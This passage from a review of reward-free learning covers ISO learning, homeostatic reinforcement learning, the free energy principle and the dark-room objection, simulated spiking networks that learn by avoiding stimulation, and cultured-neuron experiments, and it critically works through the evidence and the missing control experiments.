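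One goal, keeping activity within bounds, is built into the neurons, and the bounds guide their changes much as the relay does in the homeostat. In lecture slides, Di Paolo (2006) treats each neuron's activity as an essential variable. The other goal, approaching lights, came from the scoring, which took place outside the robot and ended before the swap. Di Paolo returned to the problem in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010), where he asks whether a self-sustaining habit could give an agent its own norms.

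### Learning to act before a reflex

A learner can also start with a reflex that does roughly the right thing, but too late. Porr and Wörgötter (2003), in *Isotropic Sequence Order Learning*, give the example of a hand that pulls back from a hot surface. The reflex limits the damage but cannot prevent the pain that triggers it. Heat reaches the skin before the hand touches the surface, so an animal that learned to pull back when it felt the warmth could avoid the pain. In the earlier *Learning a Forward Model of a Reflex* (2002), they describe this lateness as an objective problem that any reflex has, and learning as the way to solve it.

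Their learner has one output, $v$, which drives a motor. In the simplest version it has two inputs: an early signal, such as warmth, and a late signal, which triggers the reflex. A filter turns each brief input into a wave that fades over time, so that a trace of the early signal remains when the late one arrives. If $u_1$ is the filtered early signal and $u_0$ the filtered late one, then

$$v = \rho_0 u_0 + \rho_1 u_1, \qquad \frac{d\rho_1}{dt} = \mu\, u_1 \frac{dv}{dt}$$

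The weights $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ set how strongly each signal drives the motor, and $\mu$ is a small learning rate. At the start, $\rho_0 = 1$ and $\rho_1 = 0$, so only the reflex drives the motor.

When the late signal arrives, the output rises, which makes $dv/dt$ positive. The trace of the early signal, $u_1$, is still positive at that moment, so $\rho_1$ grows. After repeated pairings, the early signal can move the motor by itself. If the signals come in the opposite order, $\rho_1$ falls. This dependence on order resembles spike-timing-dependent plasticity, but the model uses continuous signals instead of spikes.

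Once the agent acts early enough, the reflex no longer occurs and $u_0$ is zero. The output is then just $\rho_1 u_1$, and the change in $\rho_1$ over one complete wave is approximately

$$\mu \rho_1 \int u_1 \frac{du_1}{dt}\, dt = \mu \rho_1 \left[\frac{u_1^2}{2}\right]_{\text{start}}^{\text{end}} = 0$$

because the wave starts and ends at zero. Learning stops without any part of the system checking whether it has succeeded. The approximation treats $\rho_1$ as constant during the wave, which is reasonable only if $\mu$ is small. In Porr and Wörgötter's simulations, the weight almost stopped growing at a low learning rate but continued to grow at a rate ten times higher.

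Porr and Wörgötter tested the rule on a real robot with three collision sensors and two range finders. The collision sensors triggered a built-in retreat. The range finders responded to obstacles about 15 centimetres away, and at first had no effect on the motors. Since the delay between detecting an obstacle and hitting it varied, each range finder fed ten filters that together covered delays from about 50 to 500 milliseconds. The robot learned to avoid collisions after no more than 20 pairings of the two signals. In most runs it then kept driving and steered away from obstacles. In others it stopped in front of an obstacle or rocked back and forth. Porr and Wörgötter count both results as successes because both prevent collisions.

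In this system, the agent learns what to do from the unwanted event. Each collision strengthens the connection from the range finder to the retreat, whereas in the worked example of spike-timing-dependent plasticity an extra pulse weakens the connection that produced the act. This robot also starts with a useful movement and learns to make it sooner, while the wall-avoiding robot of Sinapayen and colleagues had to find one by chance.

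Porr and Wörgötter describe the learning as free of rewards, and the equations support this because the same rule applies to both inputs, and the late signal differs from the early one only in its starting weight and timing. The companion paper, *ISO Learning Approximates a Solution to the Inverse-Controller Problem* (2003), likewise describes an environment with no teacher to evaluate the agent's actions.

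But the goal is still built into the reflex. The sensor that triggers it determines what the robot avoids, and the movement it produces determines how the robot responds. If the builders had wired the collision sensors to drive the robot forwards, the same rule would have taught the robot to speed up as it approached a wall. Porr's thesis, *Sequence-learning in a self-referential closed-loop behavioural system*, reports that avoiding a reflex can also solve a task in which the robot has to approach something. If the reflex is a turn towards an object, making the same turn earlier is a way of approaching it.

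### Writing the goal in

Homeostatic reinforcement learning keeps an explicit goal. Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn from experience to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is usually taken as given, but in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), Keramati and Gutkin derive the reward from the needs of the body.

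They describe the body as a list of internal quantities, such as glucose and temperature, each with a set point, or ideal value. Drive measures how far the body is from its set points:

$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i \left|h_i^* - h_{i,t}\right|^n}$$

Here $h_{i,t}$ is the value of quantity $i$ at time $t$, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and $H_t$ stands for all the quantities together. The constants $n$ and $m$ control how steeply drive rises with distance. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that it causes:

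$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

The same food can be rewarding or unpleasant depending on the animal's internal state. If the only regulated quantity is an energy store with a set point of 10, setting $n = 4$ and $m = 2$ makes drive the squared distance from the set point. An animal with a store of 6 then has a drive of 16. Eating a meal worth 2 units brings the store to 8 and the drive to 4, for a reward of 12. A second identical meal brings the store to 10 and the drive to zero, for a reward of only 4. A third would raise the store to 12, past the set point, and give a reward of −4.

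Another animal first wanders off, so that its store falls from 6 to 4, and then finds a meal that adds 6. Its rewards are −20 and 36. These add up to 16, the same as 12 plus 4, because the total depends only on where the store starts and ends. The learner prefers the direct route only if it gives later rewards less weight. If a reward one step later counts for 90% as much, the direct route is worth $12 + 0.9 \times 4 = 15.6$, and the detour is worth $-20 + 0.9 \times 36 = 12.4$.

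Keramati and Gutkin proved that this holds in general. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, rearranging the sum of rewards gives

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t} \gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

The starting drive is fixed, so the reward on the left can increase only if the future drive on the right decreases. This makes seeking reward the same problem as keeping the body stable.

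In this theory, the goal is the set points inside the learner. They pass the test for an explicit goal because changing a set point changes what the agent learns. With a set point of 6 instead of 10, the first meal in the example would give a reward of −4. However, an agent that has stored only how much reward each action gave in the past would need some new meals before its behaviour changed, so it could fail an outcome devaluation test.

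In homeostatic reinforcement learning, external stimulation matters only if it affects the body. If a harmless light flashes beside the agent and a lever turns it off, the agent gains nothing by pressing the lever, because its energy store stays the same. A network that learns by stimulation avoidance may well learn to press it.

### Surprise and free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the free energy principle, which replaces the list of bodily needs with one quantity. *Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents* (2022) explains the principle's starting point: a living thing has a boundary between inside and outside, and keeps its internal states within a narrow range. To do so, it must on average avoid observations that are improbable for the kind of thing it is.

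The measure of improbability is surprise, which for an observation $o$ is

$$S(o) = -\ln p(o)$$

where $p(o)$ is the probability that the organism's model gives to that observation. An observation with a probability of 0.99 has a surprise of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.61. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017), a review of the mathematics, warns that this has little to do with feeling surprised, and prefers the term "surprisal". Nor does a "model" have to be anything the organism is aware of. It can be a set of probabilities encoded in the state of its brain.

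An organism usually can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to add up every hidden cause that might have produced the observation. Free energy is a quantity that it can calculate. *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025), a recent theoretical paper, derives the standard relation between the two:

$$F = D_{\text{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big] - \ln p(o)$$

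The hidden state of the world is $s$, and $q(s)$ is the organism's current estimate of it. The first term measures how far this estimate is from the best one the model allows, given the observation. This term can't be negative, so free energy is never less than surprise.

For example, suppose an agent's model gives a 20% chance that a wall is near. The model also puts the chance of a signal from the touch sensor at 90% if a wall is near and 10% if it isn't. The overall probability of a signal is then $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$, so a signal has a surprise of 1.35. If the sensor fires and the agent goes on believing that there is a 20% chance of a wall, its free energy is 1.86. It can reduce the free energy in several ways:

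- Updating the estimate to the correct value, a 69% chance of a wall, brings free energy down to 1.35. The surprise itself stays the same.
- Learning that walls are common here raises the probability of a signal, so the next one is less surprising.
- Moving away from the wall replaces the signal with silence, which has a probability of 0.74 and a surprise of only 0.30.

The first two change the agent's predictions, and the third changes what it observes. When an agent plans ahead, it chooses the action that it expects to result in the least free energy. Researchers call this active inference.

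The third way looks just like stimulation avoidance, but only because this model happens to make signals less likely than silence. Suppose instead that strong pulses have been arriving every 10 milliseconds for a long time, and the model now gives each pulse a probability of 0.99. Pulses and silence then swap places:

| What the model expects | What happens | Surprise | Stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
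| A pulse (99%) | A pulse | 0.01 | Yes |
| A pulse (99%) | Silence | 4.61 | No |
| Silence (99%) | A pulse | 4.61 | Yes |
| Silence (99%) | Silence | 0.01 | No |

An agent that has learned to expect the pulses gains almost nothing by stopping them. A stimulation-avoiding network can still learn to stop them, because each pulse makes its input neurons fire, however regular the pulses are. This difference is the basis for an experiment in which cultured neurons play the video game *Pong* and receive regular stimulation after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss. Input suppression is closer to changing a prediction than to acting.

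In the free energy principle, the probabilities in an agent's model define its goal. Those that stay fixed act as targets. If experience can revise all of them, the agent has no preferred condition, only a tendency to make its model fit whatever happens.

Set points are a special case of such targets. Suppose a model gives an energy store a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a variance of 0.5. The surprise of a store of $h$ is then $(h - 10)^2$, the drive from the earlier example, plus a constant. When the store rises from 6 to 8, surprise falls by 12, which equals the reward for the first meal. In this case, the theories' targets have the same mathematical form, although the terms for them differ.

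### The dark room

The dark room objection to the free energy principle is that organisms that act to minimise surprise should apparently look for a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unexpected ever happens in it. Animals usually explore, play and seek out novelty instead, sometimes at considerable risk.

In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), Friston, Thornton and Clark reply that how surprising a room is depends on the organism's model, which its body and evolutionary history shape. An animal whose species has always lived by moving about and finding food should expect light, movement and meals. It would find endless darkness and hunger very surprising, so it should leave a dark room, whereas a creature adapted to caves would have no reason to.

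This reply works only if experience does not overturn the relevant expectations. Suppose an animal starts as if it had already seen 99 hours of light and one of darkness, and updates its expectations by counting. Its first hour in the dark room has a surprise of 4.61. After 98 hours there, it gives darkness a probability of one half, and the next dark hour has a surprise of 0.69. After 900 hours, the surprise falls to 0.10, and an animal still in the room would have little reason to leave. To rule this out, Friston and colleagues need some expectations, such as that of being fed, to stay fixed however much contrary evidence arrives.

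Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, argue that this saves the theory by making it too easy to satisfy. A theorist can say that an animal that explores expected to explore, and that one that hides expected to hide. Any behaviour counts as minimising surprise given the right expectations, so the principle no longer explains why the animal does one thing rather than another. An expectation of food that persists through days of hunger also looks much more like a desire than a prediction.

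Defenders of the principle gave two main answers in the same year. Seth and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, point out that an agent that plans ahead has a reason to seek information, and a dark room offers almost none. Expected free energy includes a term for the uncertainty an action would resolve, so an unexplored place can attract the agent even if the observations there are hard to predict.

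Curiosity may lead an agent out of the dark room only temporarily. Suppose the mismatch with the agent's preferences is 0.1 in the room and 0.7 outside. If going outside would also resolve 1 unit of uncertainty, the expected free energy of leaving is $0.7 - 1 = -0.3$, which is lower than the 0.1 for staying, so the agent leaves. Once it has nothing left to learn outside, the expected free energy of being there rises to 0.7 and the agent returns to the room. Its preferences therefore determine where it ends up, unless the world keeps changing, in which case it might never run out of things to learn.

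In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark defend those preferences. They argue that organisms hold optimistic predictions about conditions they can bring about, and make the predictions come true by acting on them. This explains how a prediction could guide behaviour before it is accurate. It doesn't explain why an organism is optimistic about some conditions and not others, as Sun and Firestone wanted the theory to do.

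Their objection is weakest where researchers can learn the expectations in advance. If physiologists find that an animal keeps its body temperature near 37°C, a theorist can build that value into the model and predict what the animal will do in a cold room. The prediction could turn out wrong, so the theory is not empty in this case. But the value came from studying the animal, not from the free energy principle, which supplies a common way to write down such targets and combine them with uncertainty.

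The problem hardly arises for theories that start with bodily needs, because an animal in a dark room uses up its energy. If the energy store in the earlier example loses 1 unit an hour, it falls from 10 to 6 in four hours and drive rises from zero to 16, so any action that leads to food becomes rewarding. In Ashby's system, the falling store would eventually cross a limit and set off a new search. The neurons in Di Paolo's robot have no such store, so they would start to change in the dark only if the lack of light pushed their activity out of bounds.

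Learning by stimulation avoidance is much more exposed to the dark-room problem, because it includes no need that grows without stimulation. Sinapayen and colleagues accept that their networks can end up in the equivalent of a dark room, and Porr and Wörgötter's robots that stopped in front of obstacles did something very similar. As a theory of how a simple network changes, stimulation avoidance predicts this behaviour. This is a problem only if someone offers the theory as a complete account of why animals act.

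Ashby quotes an observation by the biologist Herbert Jennings which suggests that such an account would need something besides avoiding stimulation to explain why an animal returns to a stimulus it has escaped. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal, lives attached to a surface inside a tube and feeds by drawing water towards its mouth. When Jennings added a cloud of carmine grains to the water, the animal first bent away, then briefly reversed the current, and finally contracted into its tube. Avoiding stimulation explains this retreat, since the grains no longer reached the animal inside the tube. But it couldn't feed there, and after about half a minute it came out again into the same cloud.

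## Simulated networks that learn to stop their own stimulation

In a simulation, researchers can follow every connection as it changes and check directly whether a local timing rule produces avoidance. *Learning by Stimulation Avoidance as a Primary Principle of Spiking Neural Networks* (2015), the first paper on the idea, describes networks that learned firing patterns from random starting connections. It calls removing the stimulus a reward and applying it a punishment, but the networks received no signal other than the stimulus. The 2017 paper with the wall-avoiding robot starts with networks of three neurons and builds up to a hundred, and its results become harder to interpret as the networks grow.

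### From three neurons to a hundred

The smallest network in the 2017 paper is the three-neuron one described earlier. When the output neuron's spikes stopped the stimulus, the direct connection from input to output grew fastest, even if it started out weaker than the others. That connection shrank when the spikes started the stimulus instead. Connections from a strongly stimulated neuron otherwise tend to grow, so Sinapayen and colleagues worried that every weight in a larger network might reach its maximum. This is one reason their hundred-neuron networks include inhibitory neurons.

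The networks had to learn a task that Shahaf and Marom had devised for cultured neurons. Ten neurons received the stimulus. It stopped if at least four of the ten neurons in one group, zone A, fired in the same millisecond while fewer than four fired in another group, zone B. If this didn't happen within 10 seconds, the stimulus stopped anyway. After a rest of one to two seconds, it began again. A network counted as having learned the task once its reaction time fell below 4 seconds and stayed there. Of 20 networks, 18 learned within the 400 seconds allowed. They took 187 ± 16 seconds on average, and their reaction times afterwards averaged 389 ± 54 milliseconds.

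Without stimulation, no network succeeded, so background noise alone doesn't produce the pattern. The comparison doesn't show that stopping the stimulus matters, because a network that simply became more excitable under stimulation might also produce the pattern sooner. An open-loop control would have tested this, but Sinapayen and colleagues report one only for the robot.

Sinapayen and colleagues designed the task to make zone A active and keep zone B quiet, but they found that zone B's firing rate rose as much as zone A's. The two zones had come to fire at different moments, so zone A often fired without zone B, and the reverse was just as common. The stopping rule allowed this because it checked zone B only in the millisecond when zone A fired. The networks could therefore meet the criterion without favouring either zone, a result the paper calls "superficial" selective learning.

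Sinapayen and colleagues suspected that bursts were the cause, so they tried the task again in two kinds of network that burst less. One kind had stronger noise and only 20 connections per neuron. The other had nearly all possible connections and the same brief weakening of rapid spikes as the robot's network. In both, whenever a neuron in zone B fired, they also applied a punishment, the short burst of stimulation to the other excitatory neurons described earlier. Zone A then fired more than zone B. In the second kind of network, half of zone A's neurons ended up in the highest band of firing rates, and half of zone B's in the lowest. These networks had no direct connections from input to output, so the learning had to work through intermediate neurons.

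Suppressing bursts did not make the networks selective by itself. When Sinapayen and colleagues ran the sparse, noisy networks without the punishment, the two zones fired equally on average, and individual networks drifted at random towards favouring one or the other. The stopping rule in this version did not involve zone B. These networks therefore needed the punishment to become selective. It is less clear whether burst suppression was also necessary, because Sinapayen and colleagues report no run that used the punishment in networks that still burst.

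### Does the robot steer away from walls?

The robot's results need a baseline. If its position were spread evenly over the area it can reach, its centre would be within 80 pixels of a wall about 22% of the time:

$$1 - \frac{840^2}{950^2} \approx 0.22$$

Here 950 pixels is the width of the square that the robot's centre can reach, and 840 pixels is the width of the part more than 80 pixels from any wall. The trained robot's 43% is about twice this baseline. The open-loop figures are higher, at 64% under constant stimulation and over 80% with matched average stimulation. A robot that drives into a wall stays there until it turns, so much of the difference between the three figures may come from how soon the robot gets free.

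Sinapayen and colleagues attribute the 64% to random turning, because constant stimulation makes the network very active and some of the resulting turns free the robot from walls. By 400 seconds, when the closed-loop robot was starting to improve, the constantly stimulated one had received about ten times as much input per millisecond (16 mV against 1.54 mV). The closed-loop robot did better with much less input, so more stimulation can't explain its advantage.

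The timing of a robot's turns might be enough to keep it away from walls, even if it doesn't steer away from them. Suppose the robot turns at random when a wall stimulates it and drives straight the rest of the time. It would get away from walls quickly and then cross the open floor without wandering back. Biologists call such undirected responses kineses, and call movements directed towards or away from a stimulus taxes.

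A robot that hits a wall head on has to turn more than 90 degrees to drive away, which takes four 30-degree turns in the same direction. If each turn is equally likely to go left or right, the robot needs 16 turns on average before it has made four more in one direction than the other. Turning at random is less efficient than steering, but each turn takes only one spike from any of the 20 output neurons, so an active network could still turn the robot away quickly.

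The learning curve doesn't settle the question either. The robot improved over time, so something in the network changed, but the default growth of connections from stimulated neurons could make the robot turn more near walls without making it turn the right way.

Sinapayen and colleagues also varied the sensors' sensitivity. The robots did not learn below 5 mV. Performance improved up to 7 mV, then levelled off, with the robots spending about 40% of their time near walls. This threshold fits both explanations, since a weak signal may not make the output neurons fire.

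The simplest way to distinguish them would be to count left and right turns separately when only one sensor is active. A robot that steers should turn right when the wall is on its left. Experimenters could also hold the connections fixed after training and swap the two sensors at random each time the robot approaches a wall. The network would still receive stimulation near walls, but no reliable information about which side the wall was on. A robot that steers by side should then get worse at avoiding walls, while one that only turns more near walls should do as well as before.

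A further test, a yoked control, would show whether the robot learned from controlling the stimulation or only from being stimulated. During training, a second network would receive the first robot's sensor input. Experimenters would then fix the second network's connections and let it drive a robot, using that robot's own sensors. If this robot avoided walls equally well, the first robot's control over its stimulation would have added nothing to what it learned. Sinapayen and colleagues report none of these tests.

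### Inputs that the network cannot control

The simulations in *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020) compare controllable and uncontrollable stimulation more closely. Masumori and colleagues used networks of 100 neurons, with ten input neurons that received 100 pulses a second. In the closed loop, the pulses stopped for one to two seconds if more than five of the ten output neurons fired within 10 milliseconds of a pulse. In the open loop, the pulses stopped at random moments. The weakening part of the timing rule was slightly larger than the strengthening part, as in the earlier worked example.

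The two conditions used the same neurons and the same learning rule but differed in how the pulses stopped. In 20 networks under each condition, the average weight of the connections from the input neurons rose in the closed loop and fell in the open loop. Almost all the connections from uncontrollable inputs ended with weights near zero.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate control, however, because the two conditions can also differ in how many pulses arrive before each pause. Suppose a network cannot affect the pulses, and its output neuron fires 5 milliseconds after each one. Every spike except the last changes the connection by −0.115, because another pulse follows. The last spike adds 0.774, because the train happens to end there. For a train of $n$ pulses, the total change is

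$$0.774 - 0.115(n-1)$$

which is positive for trains of up to seven pulses and negative for longer ones. Seven pulses last less than a tenth of a second.

A closed-loop network that has learned to respond promptly receives short trains of stimulation. If a yoked network received the same trains without controlling them, its connections from the input neurons could also grow. The open-loop condition does not rule this out, because its random pauses need not produce trains of the same length. A yoked control would show how much of the difference comes from control itself and how much from the shorter trains.

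### Silencing a predictable stimulus

Networks can also reduce a stimulus's effect by predicting it. In a simulation, Masumori and colleagues (2019) sent a signal to one excitatory neuron before stimulating a second, the target. An inhibitory neuron learned from this signal to silence the target just as its stimulus arrived. As a control, they stimulated a third excitatory neuron at random times. As the network learned, the target fired less and less, while the firing of the other two changed little. A general loss of excitability can't explain this result, because it would have reduced the firing of all three.

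The network also learned to silence three target neurons that were stimulated at the same time. When the three stimuli came one after another, it silenced only the first target. To silence all three, it needed 15 connections between each excitatory neuron and the inhibitory one, with delays from 1 to 15 milliseconds, so that some connections could carry the signal to the later targets. In random networks of a hundred neurons, without these delays, the firing rate of a group of target neurons fell to nearly that of neurons that received no stimulus.

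Masumori and colleagues count silencing an input neuron as avoidance, although the stimulus still arrives, because it has the same effect on the rest of the network as removing the stimulus. This equivalence holds for the timing rule, which depends only on spikes, but not for a body that the stimulus can damage, since a hand that no longer feels heat can still burn.

They propose that a single network could act on stimuli it can control, predict those it can't control but can anticipate, and suppress the rest. They left testing this for future work. Even taken together, the existing simulations don't test it, because the simulations of input suppression and prediction used different versions of the timing rule and let different connections change.

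### Informational closure

Masumori and Ikegami, in *Spiking neural networks produce informational closure by stimulus avoidance* (2023), connect these kinds of learning to informational closure, a general measure of a system's independence from its surroundings. A system is informationally closed if, once we know its current state, knowing the state of its environment doesn't help us predict its next state. In the experiments they report, networks that avoid stimuli become more informationally closed.

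Bertschinger and colleagues introduced the measure, and Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2020), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, set out its mathematics. (They use it in a theory of consciousness, but the definition doesn't depend on that theory.) If $Y_t$ is the state of the system at time $t$ and $E_t$ the state of its environment, the flow of information from environment to system is

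$$J_t = I(Y_{t+1}; E_t \mid Y_t)$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. The bar means "given that we already know". The system is closed when $J_t = 0$.

This can happen trivially, if the system ignores its surroundings. Chang and colleagues therefore also define non-trivial closure, which is how much the environment tells us about the system's next state, minus the part that the current state doesn't already contain:

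$$\text{NTIC}_t = I(Y_{t+1}; E_t) - I(Y_{t+1}; E_t \mid Y_t)$$

In a hypothetical example, a network is either active or quiet at each step. At first, it becomes active whenever the stimulus was on in the previous step.

| Situation | What the environment tells us about the next state | What it adds to the current state ($J$) | Non-trivial closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stimulus is on at random, half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
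| The same stimulus, but the network has lost its input connections | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The stimulus strictly alternates between on and off | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Input suppression leads to the case in the second row, where the network is closed only because the stimulus no longer affects it. In the third row, we can already infer what the stimulus is doing from the network's current state, so observing the stimulus adds no information.

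Successful escape also reduces the flow because an environment that hardly varies can't provide much information. If a network reduces the time a stimulus is on from 50% to 1%, $J$ can be no more than 0.08 bits, however strongly the network still reacts. This helps explain why avoidance and closure go together. A fall in $J$ alone can't be used to tell whether a network has escaped a stimulus, predicted it or stopped responding to it.

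Closure also does not show that a system controls itself. In the third row, the stimulus completely determines what the network does, and the network has learned nothing. Chang and colleagues call this "passive adaptation" and distinguish it from modelling the environment, although both can have the same closure. An experimenter could tell them apart only by interfering, for example by skipping one stimulus and checking whether the network continued the alternation.

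### Larger networks and a humanoid robot

A method that works for a hundred neurons could fail for thousands, because signals have further to travel and more activity competes with them. Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami studied this problem in a 2017 conference paper. Masumori's doctoral thesis, *Homeostasis by Action, Prediction, Selection in Embodied Neural Networks*, describes simulations of up to 3,000 neurons on a version of the task with zones A and B.

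Masumori concedes in the thesis that some of the earlier conditions were "somewhat unnatural", such as stimulating the input neurons every millisecond and punishing the network by stimulating nearly all of it. In the new version, the input neurons received 100 pulses a second. If zone B fired more than zone A, an extra pulse went to those neurons only. Masumori measured success as zone A's spikes minus zone B's, divided by their total. A network scores 0 if the zones fire equally, and 0.5 if zone A fires three times as much as zone B. This measure would have revealed the superficial solution to the first task. The control networks received both kinds of stimulation at random.

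Learning networks of 100 neurons did better than the controls when each neuron had between 40 and 90 connections, and did best with 50. With 50 connections per neuron, networks of 1,000 neurons learned more slowly, and larger ones did not learn. Networks of 3,000 neurons succeeded when Masumori gave each neuron 300 connections, although results varied more across the five networks. Larger networks may need more connections per neuron to keep the path from input to output short.

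Masumori estimated that learning by stimulation avoidance could work in networks of about 50,000 neurons, but did not simulate any that large. The estimate comes from simulations of a single chain of neurons, which learned only if the signal passing along it was at least 0.4 times as strong as the noise. Masumori then used the wiring of random networks to calculate how large they could become before the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 0.4. Sinapayen and colleagues (2019) later wrote that a network of 60,000 neurons cannot learn even simple behaviours, which is a stronger claim than an estimate can support.

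The thesis treats the figure as support for the timing rule, because Shahaf and Marom's cultures contained 10,000 to 50,000 neurons. This is weak support, because the cultures show that living networks of that size can learn but don't test whether larger ones fail, as the predicted limit implies.

Masumori also connected a simulated network of 1,000 neurons to Alter, a humanoid robot with air-driven joints, during an exhibition at a Tokyo museum in 2016. In one task, the network received stimulation when visitors stood near the robot, and the stimulation stopped for 1.65 seconds if Alter raised a hand. The success rate rose to nearly 70%. In another task, the stimulation grew with the gap between a joint's target position and its actual position. The success rate rose to about 75%, and the arms moved more smoothly.

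The two tasks show how the same kind of network can learn different behaviour when experimenters change what triggers the stimulus. They are weaker evidence about how it learns, because the thesis reports no open-loop comparison for either. The number of output neurons firing set the position of each joint, so if more firing lifted the arm, a general increase in firing could have raised a hand without the network learning anything about the visitors. Timing is also a problem, because Alter's joints updated only every 50 milliseconds, and Masumori found that simulated networks of a hundred neurons learned an action only if it took effect within about 40 milliseconds of the stimulus.

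### Tuning, replication and real brains

Masumori's results on connections fit an earlier search by Sinapayen and colleagues, who varied the number of connections and the spread of initial weights in networks that only had to make one zone fire. Learning worked best with 20 to 30 connections per neuron. With fewer, there might be no path from input to output, and with more, they suspect that bursts interfered. The spread of initial weights made little difference, so it did not need careful tuning. However, they measured learning as the rise in the output zone's firing rate, which would also rise if the network simply became more excitable.

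Learning with an explicit goal can also be sensitive to settings. *Synaptic bundle theory for spike-driven sensor-motor system* (2025) examines networks whose timing rule depends on a reward signal and whose spikes drive motors directly. These networks learned only when they had between 6 and 20 motor neurons and their connections were divided into no more than eight groups that could change independently. Spiking networks may be difficult to train for movement with or without a reward.

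One working network is enough to prove that avoidance doesn't require a reward signal. Tuning matters more for the claim that it is widespread. If avoidance appears only within a narrow range of noise, wiring and stimulus strength, there is less reason to expect it in any given network with a timing rule and a body. The design of the task matters too, because researchers chose which neurons would stop the stimulus, made the effect nearly immediate and, in the selective task, had to add a punishment to get the result they wanted.

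Nearly all of these simulations come from Sinapayen, Masumori, Ikegami and their collaborators. As of 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the experiments with the selective task or the wall-avoiding robot. The closest work by others is *Spatial Memory in a Spiking Neural Network with Robot Embodiment*, in which a network with a related kind of plasticity learned to keep a robot out of dangerous parts of an arena. The robot still entered them sometimes, which let it relearn when a dangerous zone moved. But the network forms an internal representation of the arena, so its success doesn't show that ending a stimulus is enough for learning.

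These simulations show that a local timing rule in a closed loop is enough to make a network better at stopping a stimulus, without any reward signal. The clearest example is the three-neuron network, where the decisive connection is visible. The simulations can't show that brains learn this way, because other mechanisms might produce the same behaviour and real neurons may not follow the simulated rule. Masumori notes that researchers have observed spike-timing-dependent plasticity only under limited conditions, and that its classic form fails to predict some of the changes that follow three or four spikes in quick succession.

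Masumori also considers a flipped timing rule, which would weaken connections where the usual rule strengthens them and should make a network seek stimulation. Researchers have not widely found such a rule in living tissue, which Masumori takes as a sign that avoiding stimulation helped animals survive. But the usual rule may be common for other reasons. It strengthens connections from neurons that help make others fire, which would be useful for learning about causes whether or not an animal needed to avoid anything.

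The thesis suggests that learning by stimulation avoidance might work in animals with small nervous systems, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and the leech, which has about 8,400. Timing is probably a bigger obstacle than size. Sinapayen and colleagues (2019) point out that in fruit flies the timing rule works over milliseconds, while behaviour takes seconds. They suggest that neurons could bridge the gap if they kept responding after a stimulus ended, but their simulations assumed that actions take effect immediately.

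## Living neurons trained by removing a stimulus

Experiments on cultured neurons can test whether removing a stimulus teaches a network whose learning rule nobody programmed. The timing problem is worse in these experiments because researchers usually leave a second or more between pulses.

### Growing a network on electrodes

To make a culture, researchers take brain tissue from newborn or unborn rats, separate the cells with enzymes and spread them over a small dish with electrodes in its floor. As Eytan describes, the neurons start growing fibres within hours. Over the next few weeks they form a dense random network in which each neuron receives input from hundreds of others. They fire sporadically at first, then in strong bursts, and after about a month in a more varied way, although bursts remain common. Yaron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model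 systems for self-organized prediction*, caution that such a network lacks both the architecture of a brain and the structured input a brain gets from the senses.

A standard array has about 60 electrodes that can each pick up spikes from a nearby neuron or deliver a pulse of current. A pulse makes some neurons fire directly, within about 20 milliseconds. Activity may then circulate through the network for up to a few hundred milliseconds. This later activity passes through many connections and varies widely between pulses, so training could make a particular late response more reliable.

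### Shahaf and Marom's procedure

Shahaf and Marom used cultures of 10,000 to 50,000 neurons. Their procedure, from *Learning in networks of cortical neurons* (2001), works as follows:

1. Choose a site to stimulate, and an electrode elsewhere that responds to about one pulse in ten. A response is a spike 40 to 60 milliseconds after the pulse.
2. Deliver a pulse every one to three seconds.
3. Stop when the chosen electrode has responded to at least two of the last ten pulses, or after ten minutes if it never does.
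4. Leave the culture alone for five minutes, then go back to step 2.

The number of pulses needed in each cycle gives a learning curve. In the simple, one-electrode version of the task, this number fell over the first ten or so cycles in every culture. When Shahaf and Marom removed the feedback, so that the culture's responses no longer determined when the pulses stopped, the curve did not fall, so repeated stimulation alone is not enough to lower it. To show that control over the stimulus made the difference, they would also have needed a yoked culture.

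The learning curve exaggerates small changes in a culture's responsiveness, so a slight drift can look like learning or forgetting. For example, if each pulse has an independent 10% chance of producing a response, and the count restarts in each cycle, a culture needs 26 pulses on average to give two responses within ten pulses. It needs 11 if the chance is 20%, and 74 if the chance is 5%.

The curve could also fall because the network became more excitable and responded more at every electrode, rather than because it learned one particular response. *Learning populations with hubs govern the initiation and propagation of spontaneous bursts* (2022) still scores cultures by how many of ten pulses produce the chosen response, and reports that pulses evoked more firing in general after training.

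Shahaf and Marom's selective task deals with this problem by requiring the culture to respond at one electrode but not at another. Only about half of the cultures succeeded. In simulations by Sinapayen and colleagues, some networks drifted at random towards favouring one output zone, and a culture that did the same would favour the right electrode about half the time. The successful cultures are good evidence of selective learning only if their preference was stronger than drift would produce.

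### Improvement, relapse and recovery

Le Feber and colleagues investigated why other researchers found the experiment difficult to repeat. They placed about 400,000 cells from newborn rats on each array and delivered a pulse every three to five seconds. They easily found stimulation sites where most pulses set off a burst, but had much more trouble finding an electrode that responded to one pulse in ten. When they settled for an electrode that responded to at least one in five, they usually couldn't match the original results. This is unsurprising because such an electrode already meets the criterion for stopping the stimulation.

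They made 16 attempts. In three, they found no suitable electrode, and in another three the network's response to the pulses faded so quickly that they stopped early. The ten completed experiments lasted just over five hours on average:

- Five cultures improved for about 14 cycles, got worse again around the 20th, and then improved to a stable level.
- Three needed few pulses from the start.
- Two fluctuated widely without a clear trend.

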